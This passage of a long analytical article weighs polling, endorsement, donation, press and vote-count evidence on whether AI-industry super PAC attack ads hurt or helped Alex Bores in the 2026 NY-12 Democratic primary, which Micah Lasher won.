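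### Testing the rise

Comparing a firm's later poll with its own earlier one removes much of the house effect, if the firm hasn't changed its methods. Three firms polled the race twice, but Schoen Cooperman's two polls were too close together to show a trend over the spring, which leaves GQR and Hart.

GQR had Bores going from 11 percent to 26. Hart, working for his own campaign, had him going from 19 to 21.

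A change between two polls has a wider margin of error than either poll has by itself, because luck can push the two results in opposite directions. For Hart's polls, the standard error of the change, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 404 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 400) ≈ 0.028

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about 5.5 points. Hart's two-point rise could be anything from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 7.5. The same formula gives GQR's change as 15 points, plus or minus 4.7, so luck in sampling can't explain it. (Weighting usually makes the true margins somewhat wider.)

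Another possible explanation is that GQR handled undecided voters differently in May. In its first poll, 33 percent were undecided and 3 percent chose another candidate. Published tallies of its May poll give the four leading candidates a combined 80 percent and list the other 20 percent as a single figure, without separating out undecided voters. The three other polls that month had 28 to 32 percent undecided and 4 to 10 percent for minor candidates. GQR may have dropped the undecided option from its published result or pushed people harder to name someone, or its respondents may have made up their minds.

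If the question did change, every candidate's share would have gone up without anyone gaining support. A rough correction is to scale down the May figures so that the four candidates' combined share matches the 63 percent in the first poll. That puts Bores at about 20.5 percent instead of 26. His gain falls from 15 points to nine or ten, which is still more than chance would explain.

The corrected rise is also easier to reconcile with Hart's. GQR started polling earlier, so it could have picked up a gain in the first days of March that Hart missed. The remaining difference between the two firms is only slightly larger than we would expect from chance. Together, the polls make some rise likely, though probably a smaller one than the jump from 11 to 26.

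Lasher also rose, from 14% to 20% in Hart's polls and from 11% to 23% in GQR's. His average gain across the two firms was 9 points, compared with 8.5 for Bores. Leading the Future wasn't attacking Lasher, so he gained without help from a backlash.

Both assemblymen seem to have benefited from Schlossberg's decline. He dropped 11 points in GQR's polls and five in Hart's. His support had looked weak from the start. In March, only 39 percent of his voters told Hart that they backed him strongly, compared with 56 percent of Bores's. A famous surname gives a candidate an early lead when voters don't recognize the others, and 46 percent of Hart's respondents couldn't rate Bores and 57 percent couldn't rate Lasher. Both had room to grow as more voters learned who they were.

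Lasher isn't a perfect comparison, because he had his own advantages, including Nadler's endorsement and Bloomberg's money. Bores's support might also have grown more slowly without the attacks and the response to them. But Lasher's support grew just as fast without a backlash, which makes it harder to credit a backlash for Bores's rise.

Bores's margin against Lasher is a better measure than his share alone, because a polling method that leaves many people undecided tends to lower both men's shares. In the four February polls, Bores ranged from level with Lasher to five points ahead. In the four May polls, he ranged from two points behind to four ahead. Honan's April poll, which had Lasher nine points ahead, is the only outlier among the ten. During the spring, Bores gained on Schlossberg but not on Lasher, who went on to beat him.

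### What voters had heard about Bores

The questions about what people thought of Bores provide better evidence of damage. Public Policy Polling found that 25 percent had a favorable opinion of Bores, the same as for Lasher, but 19 percent had an unfavorable opinion of Bores, compared with 9 percent for Lasher. Two weeks later, Hart asked a different question and found the same pattern. Both men had 37 percent positive ratings, but Bores had 17 percent negative ratings and Lasher had 6 percent.

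As many voters liked Bores as liked Lasher, but between two and three times as many disliked Bores, as one would expect after a winter of attack ads. Public Policy Polling asked voters about the tone of what they had recently seen, heard or read about Bores, and 56 percent answered "mostly negative" while 9 percent answered "mostly positive." At that point, spending against him was more than three times the spending for him.

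This is probably the strongest sign in the polls that the ads hurt Bores, but nobody asked the same questions before the attacks, and Bores, as a former Palantir employee, might have had more critics in Manhattan than Lasher even without the ads. In April, however, Honan found opinion evenly split on both candidates, at 42 percent each way for Bores and 38 percent each way for Lasher. Either the gap had closed by then or Honan's question drew out more criticism of everyone.

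Attack ads can give a candidate a bad reputation with some voters and still increase his vote if they also make him better known. Bores thought the ads were helping his name recognition, West Side Spirit reported in March.

In his campaign's poll that month, Hart asked people whether they had received any communications about Bores in the past few weeks. Twenty percent said they had received mostly negative ones, 14 percent said mostly positive, and 53 percent said they had received none. If the people who had received mostly negative communications leaned toward Bores, that would look like a backlash, but the results Hart released don't break the vote down that way. They do show the vote by how many of the four leading candidates people knew. Bores had 19 percent overall, 25 percent among voters who knew at least two, and 38 percent among those who knew all four.

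Neither kind of result would show that the attacks won him votes. People who follow politics closely see more political ads, and they are also more likely to know a state assemblyman and like his record. Suppose that, without any ads, Bores would have the support of 40 of 100 attentive voters and 10 of 100 inattentive ones. The ads reach 80 of the attentive voters and 20 of the inattentive ones, and lower his support by five percentage points among those reached in each group. He would then have 29 percent support among voters who saw the ads and 16 percent among those who didn't, even though the ads hurt him.

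Bores then has 29 percent among people who saw the ads and 16 percent among those who didn't. A pollster would find him 13 points stronger among voters who had seen the attacks, even though the attacks had lost him votes in both groups.

Supporting a candidate can also lead people to notice attacks on him, and his campaign emails supporters about the attacks. Many of those who saw the Palantir ad will also have seen ads supporting Bores. To separate these possibilities, a pollster would need to choose at random who saw the ads, or at least interview the same people before and after the ads ran.

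Public Policy Polling's breakdowns suggest that remembering bad news about Bores had little to do with disliking him. Among both voters aged 18 to 45 and those over 65, 58 percent said what they had heard was mostly negative. Yet the younger group viewed him favorably by 40 percent to 10, while the older group viewed him unfavorably by 26 percent to 15. Men and women also gave similar answers about the tone of what they had heard, but men liked him far more. These subgroups are small, but the differences in opinion are too large for sample size alone to explain.

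Neither Public Policy Polling nor Hart published a question asking voters who they thought had paid for the attacks, so these polls don't show how many people linked the attacks to AI investors.

### The gaps at both ends

The earliest published poll began on 4 February, about two months after the first attack ad, so there is no public baseline for measuring whether the attacks raised or lowered Bores's support. Calvin may be right that Bores was in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, but the only single-digit result on record is the 9 percent in Leading the Future's own poll, which came after its ads had started.

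That poll is also the only one taken before Public First began spending on 19 February. Every later poll was taken while groups were advertising both for and against Bores, so none of them can isolate the effect of the attacks.

The polling gap at the end of the race is a bigger problem for the claim that a backlash lifted Bores late. More than half of the attack spending and most of Public First's spending came after Emerson finished interviewing on 17 May. Bores got 34.9 percent of the vote and Lasher got 38.9 percent, each more than he had in any poll. With about 30 percent of voters undecided in mid-May, both men could beat their poll numbers without anyone changing sides.

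The AARP poll covers part of the gap, but only for older voters. Between 27 May and 1 June, it had Lasher at 32 percent and Bores at 21. Public Policy Polling's February results, adjusted to match the ages in AARP's sample, put Lasher at about 18 percent and Bores at about 15. Together, the polls suggest that Lasher gained about fourteen points among older voters and Bores about six. These figures are approximate because the age brackets don't match exactly and the firms used different methods, but they show no sign of a special surge for Bores. Older voters matter a lot here because they are the district's most reliable voters, according to Siena Research Institute.

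Bores trailed by 11 points in the AARP poll and lost by four. The poll left out every voter under 50, and Bores had always done better with younger people, so he could have been four points behind in the whole district all along rather than gaining seven points in the last three weeks.

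## Endorsements, donations and press attention

Polls can't separate the effect of the attacks from that of other events after November, but many of the people and groups who supported Bores explained why. If an endorser or donor backed him after Leading the Future targeted him, and cited the attacks as a reason, that is direct evidence of a reaction. It is weaker evidence about votes, because organizations and donors outside the district can't vote there.

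The reaction could have started before any ads ran. Bores wrote in The Nation that a caller told him on 16 November 2025 that the network had named him its top enemy and pledged "millions" against him. Three weeks later the pledge became at least $10 million. Any support he had before that call must have had another cause.

### Endorsers who named the attacks

The clearest case is Our Revolution, a progressive group that grew out of Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign and endorsed Bores in early May. Its endorsement, *Alex Bores for Congress in NY-12*, opens with the millions that "Big Tech billionaires" were spending to stop him and adds, "That tells you everything you need to know."

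Our Revolution endorsed Bores although it opposes US military aid to Israel and he supports it. Schlossberg was closer to the group's position. On the day of the endorsement, he told a synagogue forum that he backed Sanders's effort to limit the aid, according to Jewish Insider's *Bernie Sanders-aligned Our Revolution backs Bores in race for Nadler seat* (2026). Joseph Geevarghese, the group's executive director, admitted that Bores was probably not the first name people would think of as a "leftist progressive." He told Politico for *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026) that Bores stood out for his willingness to challenge corporate power.

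Our Revolution probably would not have endorsed Bores without the AI fight, but it might have done so without the super PAC attacks, because he would have been the sponsor of the RAISE Act either way. The progressive side of the race was also open because Cameron Kasky, an activist who had made criticism of Israel central to his campaign, had dropped out. Observers thought Bores was trying to take his place.

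The endorsement may also have lost Bores votes, because NY-12 is one of the most heavily Jewish districts in the country. The following week, some people at another synagogue forum booed when it came up. Jewish Insider's *Bores breaks with Our Revolution on approach to Israel* (2026) reported that Bores was "happy to partner with" Our Revolution on regulating AI but said he had told the group that he disagreed with it about Israel. He kept the endorsement, though it had made some Jewish leaders doubt his support for Israel.

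Other Jewish leaders were less worried. Michael Miller, who ran the Jewish Community Relations Council of New York for 36 years, endorsed Bores. In The Forward's *Alex Bores’ supporters disagree on Israel. They agree on him*, he said he felt assured the left-wing groups were backing Bores mostly because of AI. The AI fight seems to have given both camps a reason to overlook their disagreement over Israel. Still, the left had less to offer Bores in this district than in much of the city. Andrew Cuomo had done well there in the 2025 mayoral primary, which he lost to the democratic socialist Zohran Mamdani. Mamdani endorsed nobody in NY-12.

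Hudson Valley congressman Pat Ryan endorsed Bores in mid-May, partly because of AI. He told Politico that the super PAC spending was "10x backfiring" because voters would conclude that anyone such rich people opposed "must be doing something right." Ryan was campaigning for Bores and offered no evidence that voters were reasoning this way.

The commentator Matthew Yglesias saw a "unique value" in a Bores victory, according to The Forward, partly because it would send a message to the super PACs that had spent against Bores. That reason depended entirely on the attacks. Yglesias also thought Lasher would be an above-average congressman. The attacks could settle the choice for someone who liked both men, as plenty of voters in this primary did. But Yglesias follows AI politics professionally, and a voter would have needed to know who was behind the ads to reason as he did.

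Chi Ossé's endorsement is weaker evidence that the attacks won Bores support. The Forward reported that Ossé, a democratic socialist on the City Council, was on the campaign's list of endorsers by 17 June, but it gave no date or reason for his endorsement, so the attacks may have had nothing to do with it. His support shows that Bores's coalition extended as far left as a democratic socialist, though Ossé represents part of Brooklyn and few of his constituents could have voted in the race.

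### Unions and old alliances

The United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the city's teachers' union, endorsed Bores in May. Its president, Michael Mulgrew, said that "Big Tech billionaires and their super PAC are trying to silence him." The endorsement meets the first two conditions for a backlash because it came after the attacks and cited them.

City & State's *UFT backs Alex Bores in NY-12* (2026) pointed to a different reason for the endorsement. It reported that the UFT had close ties to the West Side political club behind Lasher and would normally have been expected to support him, but that he used to work for the charter school movement, first under Bloomberg and then at the advocacy group StudentsFirstNY. Teachers' unions generally oppose charter schools, which are publicly funded but privately run.

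The UFT's earlier decisions fit that explanation. It did not back Lasher when he ran for the State Senate in 2016, a decade before the AI attack ads. It did endorse him for reelection to the Assembly in 2024, so his past did not rule out an endorsement. Bores was a credible alternative, and the union could well have picked him regardless of the super PAC, then cited it to explain the choice.

The state teachers' union and PSC-CUNY, which represents staff at the City University of New York, had already endorsed him. Bores said that every major candidate had sought PSC-CUNY's support and that his interview with the union was about funding public education and regulating AI. His account suggests that AI policy played a role in PSC-CUNY's endorsement, but the endorsement could be explained without the attacks.

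District Council 37, the city's largest public sector union, endorsed Bores in March. Our Town's *Alex Bores Picks Up Big Endorsement from DC 37 Union* (2026) reported the endorsement alongside a poll that put him one point ahead of Lasher. Unions like to back candidates who can win, so a candidate who is rising for any reason tends to collect endorsements. Later endorsements are therefore poor evidence of why the candidate rose.

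Several other endorsements came after November and had little or nothing to do with AI. Carolyn Maloney, who used to represent the East Side in Congress, endorsed Bores in February. She had run against Nadler four years earlier, and City & State's *Former Rep. Carolyn Maloney endorses Alex Bores* (2026) described the 2026 race as a contest between their protégés. The Humane World Action Fund (2026), which judges candidates only on animal welfare, endorsed him in late May. Counting every endorsement after November as a response to the attacks would wrongly include these two.

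The labor movement responded to the attacks with money. Wimbish listed two unions among the funders of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up to answer them, and one was the American Federation of Teachers, the UFT's national parent. Funding that super PAC is a clearer response to the attacks than an endorsement, which a union can make for several reasons.

It is hard to say how many votes the unions moved. They can call their members and send volunteers, but many teachers and city workers can't afford to live in a district this rich.

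### Leading the Future's reply

Leading the Future responded that these endorsers had misunderstood the race. Vlasto told Politico that anyone who thought backing Bores meant taking on billionaires was "either foolish or needs to do a quick Google search." He said all of Bores's support came from money spent by Anthropic, its investors and groups it funded. Alyssa Cass, a spokesperson for Bores, replied that the super PAC was now claiming someone had tricked teachers, union workers and LGBTQ+ advocates into supporting him.

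Vlasto's criticism about the billionaires had some basis, because by May Larsen had pledged millions and the groups supporting Bores were together outspending Think Big. Progressives therefore could not keep tech fortunes out of the election by voting for Bores.

But endorsers could be wrong about who was backing Bores and still be reacting to the attacks. If Our Revolution endorsed him because it had heard about the billionaires attacking him but not the ones supporting him, the attacks still won him an endorsement. Vlasto's broader claim, that money explains all of Bores's support, doesn't fit the endorsements from Maloney, an old East Side ally, and an animal welfare group. Vlasto also said that the same interests had "funded his campaign launch," a claim that campaign donations can help to check.

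### Money raised before the attacks

Bores raised $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign in October 2025. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that this appeared to be the fastest start by any House candidate. Leading the Future named him as a target about four weeks later, so its announcement could not have prompted those donations.

AI safety supporters were an important source of donations. On LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, users wrote long posts urging readers to donate, and many commenters said they were giving the maximum of $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election. Vlasto was partly right about the launch, since people worried about AI did help fund it, but individual donors on a forum are not Anthropic. Some of them may have expected the industry to go after Bores, as Transformer was already predicting,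 but they supported him before it did.

Bores's campaign raised $2.2 million by the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). It raised $1 million of that after its first day. Some of that $1 million came in before 16 November, and some would have come in without the attacks, so a backlash can account for less than half of what he raised in 2025.

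The legal limit on donations makes any backlash among donors harder to see. Someone who gave $7,000 in October could not give the campaign more after the attacks began, and the people most likely to react had often already given the maximum. They could still recruit other donors or give to a super PAC, so much of the response would have appeared in outside spending.

*Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the attacks to make its request for support more urgent, saying that AI companies are trying to "destroy him utterly." But the writer, who gave the maximum, was first persuaded by an essay arguing that donations to Bores were unusually cost-effective, not by the attacks.

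The donations that came from a backlash probably paid for little before June. The campaign had spent about $1.9 million by 3 June, less than it had raised by the end of December. Some of the 2025 money was reserved for a general election that Bores never reached, so the campaign may also have needed some newer donations. But it was not short of cash in the winter, when the attack ads ran and it bought no ads of its own.

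Donations are a poor measure of Bores's local support because, as of February, most of his contributions had come from outside New York City and only 12 percent from inside the district. A national reaction to the super PAC money could have raised funds for him without changing many local voters' minds.

### From one interview to national news

Press attention has a stronger link to the attacks. On 21 November, five days after the call and before Think Big ran its first ad, WIRED published an article in which Bores said the super PAC's decision to target him had backfired. He couldn't yet have known how voters would react, but the announcement had already gotten him national coverage. This supports Mowshowitz's view that announcing the target helped Bores more than the ads did.

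Press coverage grew when Jobs and Democracy PAC entered the race in February. Bloomberg Government called the district the first battleground for rival AI companies, and other national outlets began to cover the race as part of the feud between OpenAI and Anthropic. In March, Politico Magazine published a long feature, *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Ezra Klein interviewed Bores on his New York Times podcast in April, and The New Yorker covered him in May. By June, the Times was calling the race an "AI Proxy Fight" and the Wall Street Journal "a Bitter AI War." In *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, Nichols (2026) wrote that the AI fight had drawn more attention than anything else about the contest, even though a Kennedy was running.

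Much of this coverage was about a fight between two companies, which would not have existed without the counter-spending. The attacks alone would probably have brought Bores less coverage, so some of the benefit came from the response (*R*) rather than from the attacks alone (*A*).

Attention is especially valuable to a little-known candidate in New York, where advertising is very expensive. Lis Smith, a Democratic strategist, said in *AI tried to bury this politician* (Nguyen, 2026) that Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before the AI companies targeted him and that so much exposure was "a gift." His campaign said it placed its first ad in New York on 11 May, nearly seven months after he entered the race. Cass said the campaign had expected to work hard to make voters care about AI regulation, but that the attackers "started doing that work for us" in December.

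Chris Coffey, a strategist who supported Lasher, told Politico that he had sometimes wondered whether the anti-Bores group was "in cahoots with him." This is better evidence than a similar remark from Bores's side, because Coffey had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well a rival was doing. He said that Bores had a national platform and was better known in the district than ever, but he did not say that the attacks were winning Bores votes.

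A rough calculation shows how fame could outweigh damage. In Hart's March poll, 54 percent of respondents knew enough about Bores to rate him, and 19 percent supported him. If nobody supports a candidate they can't rate, he had about 35 percent of the voters who knew him:

0.19 / 0.54 ≈ 0.35

Suppose that ads and news coverage then raised the share who knew him to 75 percent. He would still have 19 percent overall if his support among those voters fell to about 25 percent:

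0.19 / 0.75 ≈ 0.25

On these assumptions, the attacks could make voters who knew Bores much less likely to support him without lowering his total vote. The 75 percent figure is invented, and voters who notice a candidate late may differ from those who already knew him. The calculation also treats all of the new recognition as a result of the attacks, although Bores would have become better known during any normal campaign, as Lasher did.

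The publicity benefit of attack ads should shrink as the election approaches, because once most voters have heard of a candidate, another ad introduces him to few people but can still put off his supporters. Think Big spent more than half its money after mid-May, when Bores was already one of the two front-runners. The same kind of ad could therefore have helped him in January but hurt him in June.

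The campaign also told Nguyen that, in its internal polling, voters who had received negative information about Bores were more inclined to support him. That pattern could appear even if the ads were reducing his vote, as in the earlier example of attentive and inattentive voters.

Shortly before the primary, The New Yorker informally canvassed the district and found people just as concerned about affordability, Israel, Trump and the direction of the Democratic Party as about AI, according to *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026). News coverage of AI therefore doesn't show that the issue was deciding people's votes. For those voters, the coverage may have made Bores familiar without giving them a reason to choose him.

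The coverage also brought scrutiny. Bloomberg News reported conflicting accounts of Bores's departure from Palantir, which he disputed, and in May Think Big began running an ad that questioned why he had left. Stories about the AI fight repeated the accusations against him. A story Newsday carried in June included Vlasto's claim that Anthropic and "dark-money groups" were spending millions to send Bores to Congress.

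### Rivals and the money behind Bores

Lasher raised that accusation moments into the 4 June debate. He said that Anthropic was spending a million dollars to elect Bores and that a "crypto billionaire" was spending $3.5 million, Izaguirre reported. The million-dollar figure was low if Lasher meant Public First's spending, since its PAC had already spent about $3 million. Schlossberg attacked Bores's legislation, arguing that it would leave the tech industry with too much power and calling it "a dream come true" for the industry.

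Those arguments threatened Bores's appeal to Our Revolution and the UFT, which depended on his being the candidate tech billionaires feared. His rivals were telling voters that other tech billionaires had chosen him. Bores accused his rivals of spreading "Trump disinformation" from inside the party. He later said that he was "terrifying to Trump's megadonors and apparently to my opponents as well."

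Candidates usually attack rivals in debates when they think those rivals might win, so the exchange is also a sign that Bores had become a stronger contender. Izaguirre wrote that the industry's spending seemed to have elevated Bores's campaign rather than damaged it. But a candidate who benefits from attention can lose some of that benefit when rivals use it against him, and the debate took place less than three weeks before the vote.

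Schlossberg suggested on X that bots and fake accounts were working on Bores's behalf. Politico followed up and found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts supporting him, and evidence connecting them to You Can Push Back, Larsen's super PAC. Nguyen described the findings in her newsletter on the day of the primary and wrote that the super PAC had declined to comment to Politico.

The eight accounts are unlikely to have moved many votes in either direction, and Bores could not legally coordinate with the super PAC. But the accounts make online enthusiasm less reliable as evidence of a backlash against the attacks, because a paid campaign imitating a backlash can produce the same posts as real anger. By June, some of the outside groups supporting Bores had the money and the motive to pay for such posts.

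## What the vote count shows

Lasher won 41,940 votes (38.9 percent) and Bores 37,637 (34.9 percent), out of 107,890 ballots. Schlossberg received 11,719, the public health researcher Nina Schwalbe 7,819 and Conway 6,588. The remaining 2 percent includes votes for three minor candidates.

Lasher's lead over Bores hardly changed after election night. *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026) reported an 11:50 p.m. tally with Lasher 4,284 votes ahead. Ballots counted later added 1,834 votes to his total and 1,815 to Bores's.

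### One voter in fifty

Bores would have won by one vote if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, or 2 percent of everyone who voted, had picked him instead. Votes that Bores lost to other candidates or because supporters stayed home mattered half as much, since they didn't also add to Lasher's total. It would have taken 4,304 of those votes to change the result.

The attack ads could therefore have decided the race without being very effective. Think Big needed to change only one vote in fifty, and it spent about $76 for every ballot cast.

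If the attacks gained Bores votes on balance, they didn't change who won, because he would have lost by more without them. He would have been elected if the backlash had been slightly bigger.

The margin was so thin that almost any influence could have decided the race. Bloomberg's ads or Nadler's endorsement, like the attack ads, needed to move only 2 percent of voters to change the result, so Bores could have won without the attacks and also could have won without Bloomberg's ads. The vote count alone can't establish whether the attack ads moved that many voters.

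### Where the undecided voters went

The last two public polls of the whole primary electorate came from Tavern Research and Emerson in mid-May.

| Candidate | Tavern, 11–15 May | Emerson, 16–17 May | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasher | 16% | 22% | 38.9% |
| Bores | 20% | 20% | 34.9% |
| Schlossberg | 17% | 11% | 10.9% |
| Conway | 9% | 10% | 6.1% |
| Schwalbe and all others | 10% | 5% | 9.3% |
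| Undecided | 28% | 32% | |

Bores finished about 15 points above his share in Emerson's poll, and Lasher about 17 points above his. Those gains add up to almost exactly Emerson's undecided share, so the simplest reading is that late deciders split nearly evenly, much as the voters who already had a favorite did. Compared with Tavern's poll, Bores again gained 15 points but Lasher gained 23, so Lasher clearly gained more support than Bores in the last five weeks.

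The other two May polls, by Hart and GQR, also had Bores slightly ahead. He led by an average of 1.5 points across all four polls but lost the election by four points. Sampling error could account for about three points of that 5.5-point drop, but probably not all of it.

Bores lost ground to Lasher, his main rival, after those polls, when most of the AI money was spent. That makes it harder to argue that a late backlash against the spending helped him. Effective late attacks could explain the decline, but so could Bloomberg's super PAC, which more than doubled its spending on Lasher over roughly the same weeks. The pollsters may also have expected a younger electorate than the one that voted, in which case Bores's margin would have shrunk without anyone changing their mind.

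Vote totals also don't show how individual voters shifted. Bores would have the same total whether he gained 15 points from undecided voters and lost nobody, or gained 20 and lost five because of the "bought and sold" ads.

Some late deciders moved to Schwalbe without any super PAC urging them to. City & State reported that outside groups aimed all their millions at the two front-runners and that Schwalbe became better known only toward the end of the race. She still took 7 percent of the vote, more than Emerson had found for all the minor candidates combined.

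Some of the late money was also spent after some people had voted. Early voting ran from 13 to 21 June and produced 38,340 ballots, more than a third of the total. Public First did most of its spending during those days, and Guardrails Alliance's first ads appeared on the sixth day of early voting.

### Where each man won

New York reports its results by election districts, which other states call precincts. These can be grouped into State Assembly districts. Lasher represents the 69th, on the northern part of the Upper West Side. Bores represents the 73rd, which includes some of the richest blocks of the Upper East Side and runs down to Murray Hill.

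More people voted in the 67th Assembly District than in any other Assembly district in the race (Hong, Wuthmann and Bergin, *Voter data shows lower turnout, but pockets of engagement boosted insurgent candidates*, 2026). The 67th includes part of the Upper West Side and Hell's Kitchen, a younger neighborhood to the south. Lasher won the 67th as a whole, but Bores won most of Hell's Kitchen.

John Mollenkopf, a political scientist at the City University of New York, offered Hong and colleagues an explanation. He said the election districts along Riverside Park were full of "professors and intellectuals." He called Hell's Kitchen, Chelsea and Hudson Yards "Google land," where young tech workers probably knew about Bores's background in the industry and the super PAC fight around him.

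That is one of the few interpretations of the map in which the AI money helped Bores. But Mollenkopf named two factors together, and a software engineer might like a former data scientist without having heard of Leading the Future. Age alone could also explain much of the pattern, since Bores was already polling far better with younger voters in February, before most of the money arrived.

Lasher was also stronger than expected on the Upper East Side, where Bores should have done best because the voters were his own constituents. The Palantir ads may not be the reason, since Lasher had been courting those voters since the winter. Lange's *The Race at the Center of Everything*, an account of the race written about four months before the vote, describes the policy booklets Lasher mailed to thousands of households to reach East Side Democrats who didn't know his record. Each came with a letter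 from a current or former borough president familiar to them. He had already won over two East Side political clubs.

Michael Lange, who grew up in the district and writes a newsletter on New York politics, also published a forecast on the eve of the vote. *Predicting Every Block in New York City's Three Closest Congressional Races* (Lange, 2026) had Lasher beating Bores by 45 percent to 37. The actual margin was half that. Bores finished two points below his forecast share and Lasher six points below his, so by this measure the race was closer than forecast because Lasher fell short, not because Bores surged late. Lange's four numbers add up to 99 percent, which left almost no room for Schwalbe. Lange is also only one forecaster, and he picked the loser in the neighboring 13th district.

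### The West Side usually wins

A rule of thumb in Manhattan is that the West Side candidate beats the East Side candidate. The district's last open test of that rule was in 2022, when redistricting put two sitting members of Congress in the same primary. Nadler, from the West Side, got 55 percent of the vote. Carolyn Maloney, from the East Side, got 24 percent, and Suraj Patel got 19. Ballotpedia's *Nadler defeats Maloney in final incumbent-vs.-incumbent primary* (2022) notes that Maloney already represented 61 percent of the new district's population and Nadler 39 percent.

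Bores, an East Side assemblyman, lost to Lasher by four points, while Maloney lost to Nadler by 31. The AI fight is an obvious possible explanation for the difference, but Lasher was a much less established opponent than Nadler. Nadler had served three decades in the House and chaired the Judiciary Committee, while most voters in Hart's March poll couldn't rate Lasher at all. Any capable East Sider would have expected to do better against Lasher than Maloney did against Nadler.

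Bores drew a different lesson from 2022, pointing out in Our Town's *Will NY-12’s Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026) that Nadler had carried both sides of the park. He said voters were tired of hearing that geography should decide their vote. The evidence for the rule is thin, since the article's only other recent example is the 2025 primary for Manhattan borough president, in which Brad Hoylman-Sigal beat Keith Powers.

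There are reasons to expect it to hold, though. The consultant Hank Sheinkopf told Our Town that the district's lines were drawn to suit Nadler and tilt toward the West Side, which votes more heavily in Democratic primaries. The West Side's clubs and elected officials also tend to back the same candidate. Lasher became the only West Side officeholder in the race after Erik Bottcher, a West Side councilman, dropped out to run for the State Senate.

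Sheinkopf's further prediction, that Bores and Schlossberg would split the East Side vote, is less convincing. Schlossberg grew up there but had moved to Chelsea, and Chelsea News' *Early Voting Starts June 13 in Tense CD 12 Congressional Race* (2026) counted him among the West Siders. Lasher had West Side rivals too, including Schwalbe, whose 7,819 votes were nearly twice Lasher's margin over Bores.

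### An old electorate

Turnout in the district was 19 percent, about 13 points lower than in the 2025 mayoral primary. Hong and colleagues found that it fell by less than five points among voters over 75, so the decline was mostly among younger voters. That decline hurt Bores regardless of the ads' effect.

The early vote was older still. Lange put the median early voter at 63 and found that barely a third were under 50.

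A rough calculation shows how much age could matter. Suppose that Lasher kept his 11-point lead among voters aged 50 and over in AARP's poll, and that two thirds of all voters were in that group, as in the early vote. For Lasher to win by four overall, Bores must have led among younger voters by some margin *m*:

(2/3 × 11) − (1/3 × *m*) = 4, so *m* ≈ 10

Now keep everyone's preferences the same and make the electorate half over 50 and half under:

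(1/2 × 11) − (1/2 × 10) = 0.5

Lasher's lead drops to half a point, or about 540 votes. The exact numbers are unreliable because the AARP figure has a wide margin of error and Election Day voters were probably younger than early voters. But a change in who voted could have nearly erased his lead even if no voter changed their mind.

The geography of early voting also favored Lasher. In 2025 the Upper West Side and the Upper East Side cast almost the same number of early votes. In 2026 the West Side, where Lasher was strongest, cast 39 percent of the district's early ballots and the East Side 29 percent, a difference of about 3,800 ballots, though not all of those went to Lasher.

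Part of the reason may be a race that had nothing to do with AI. Lasher's run for Congress opened up his Assembly seat, and the contest between two well-supported candidates gave his neighbors a second reason to vote. During early voting, turnout was higher in his Assembly district than anywhere else in the congressional district, according to Gothamist's *Few voters casting early ballots in NYC primaries*. The election-night count that Saltonstall and Seltz published for the Assembly primary was about 25,000 votes, some of them from Morningside Heights, north of the congressional boundary.

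The attacks may have kept Bores's younger supporters at home, but turnout among voters under 34 was less than half its 2025 level in the city's four most competitive congressional primaries combined, and Think Big attacked a candidate in only one of them. Zohran Mamdani's mayoral race had drawn unusual numbers of young people in 2025, and there was no such race on this year's ballot. Mamdani campaigned hard only in other districts.

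### Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg

Lasher had very strong support from New York's Democratic officials. Nadler supported him, as did Governor Hochul, whose policy director he had been. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026) also lists the city comptroller, Mark Levine, and Hoylman-Sigal, by then borough president, among his backers. Bloomberg, another former boss, endorsed him and funded Stand For New York, the super PAC on his side.

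Walsh (2026), in *The New York City Race Where the Establishment Won*, attributes the result to the clubs, the co-op buildings that host political meetings in their basements, and what she calls "relational organizing," at least 60 years in the making. She rejects the idea that the race was about tech money, calling it a story the media told itself. Walsh lives on the Upper West Side and was delighted with the result, and much of her evidence is Lange's analysis of the early vote. That analysis shows that Lasher's neighborhood turned out, but it can't establish that the clubs were the reason.

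The effect of the endorsements is also hard to see in the polls. Nadler endorsed Lasher on 9 February (Ballotpedia, 2026), the last day of Schoen Cooperman's first poll, in which Lasher had 8 percent. Two weeks later, the same firm had him at 6 percent. The samples were too small to establish a drop, but there was clearly no large immediate gain.

The endorsement may have needed time and advertising to reach people. Lasher made his big gains between March and June, when more voters were paying attention and Bloomberg's money was funding ads. Bloomberg's name probably also helped, since Lange describes him as "robustly popular" in the district and expected his endorsement to offset Bores's appeal to professionals interested in AI. If so, it is hard to separate the effect of Bloomberg's endorsement from that of his $10 million.

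The liberal Zionist views Lasher expressed also suited the district. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reported that many Jewish voters there share them. But the leading candidates mostly agreed on Israel, so these views may have made voters comfortable with Lasher without turning them against Bores.

Those advantages would have made Lasher the favorite in any year, but nobody knows how large his margin would have been without AI money on either side.

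### Why the map can't isolate the ads

The vote count doesn't reveal the ads' effect, even with results for every few blocks of Manhattan. Measuring that effect would require comparing places where people saw the attacks with similar places where they didn't. But the whole district is in a single television market, and by February AI groups were already "flooding NY-12 with seven-figure ad buys," as Lange put it, so there was no untouched neighborhood to use for comparison.

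The vote count can't show whether the attacks hurt Bores or helped him through a backlash if the effect was the same everywhere. If the attacks had cost him three points in every neighborhood, he would still have won most of Hell's Kitchen and lost Riverside Drive, with every figure three points lower than it would otherwise have been. A backlash that gained him three points everywhere would also have left the shape of the map unchanged.

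Some voters must have seen more of the attacks than others. Older people tend to watch more television, so they probably saw more of the attacks, and Bores did worse with older voters. But he was already weak with them in February, and they were the people most likely to have voted for Nadler for decades. Think Big's records of which households got which digital ads would help isolate the ads' effect, especially if it had left out some households at random, but its public filings don't include those records.

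## Experiments on attack ads and their sponsors

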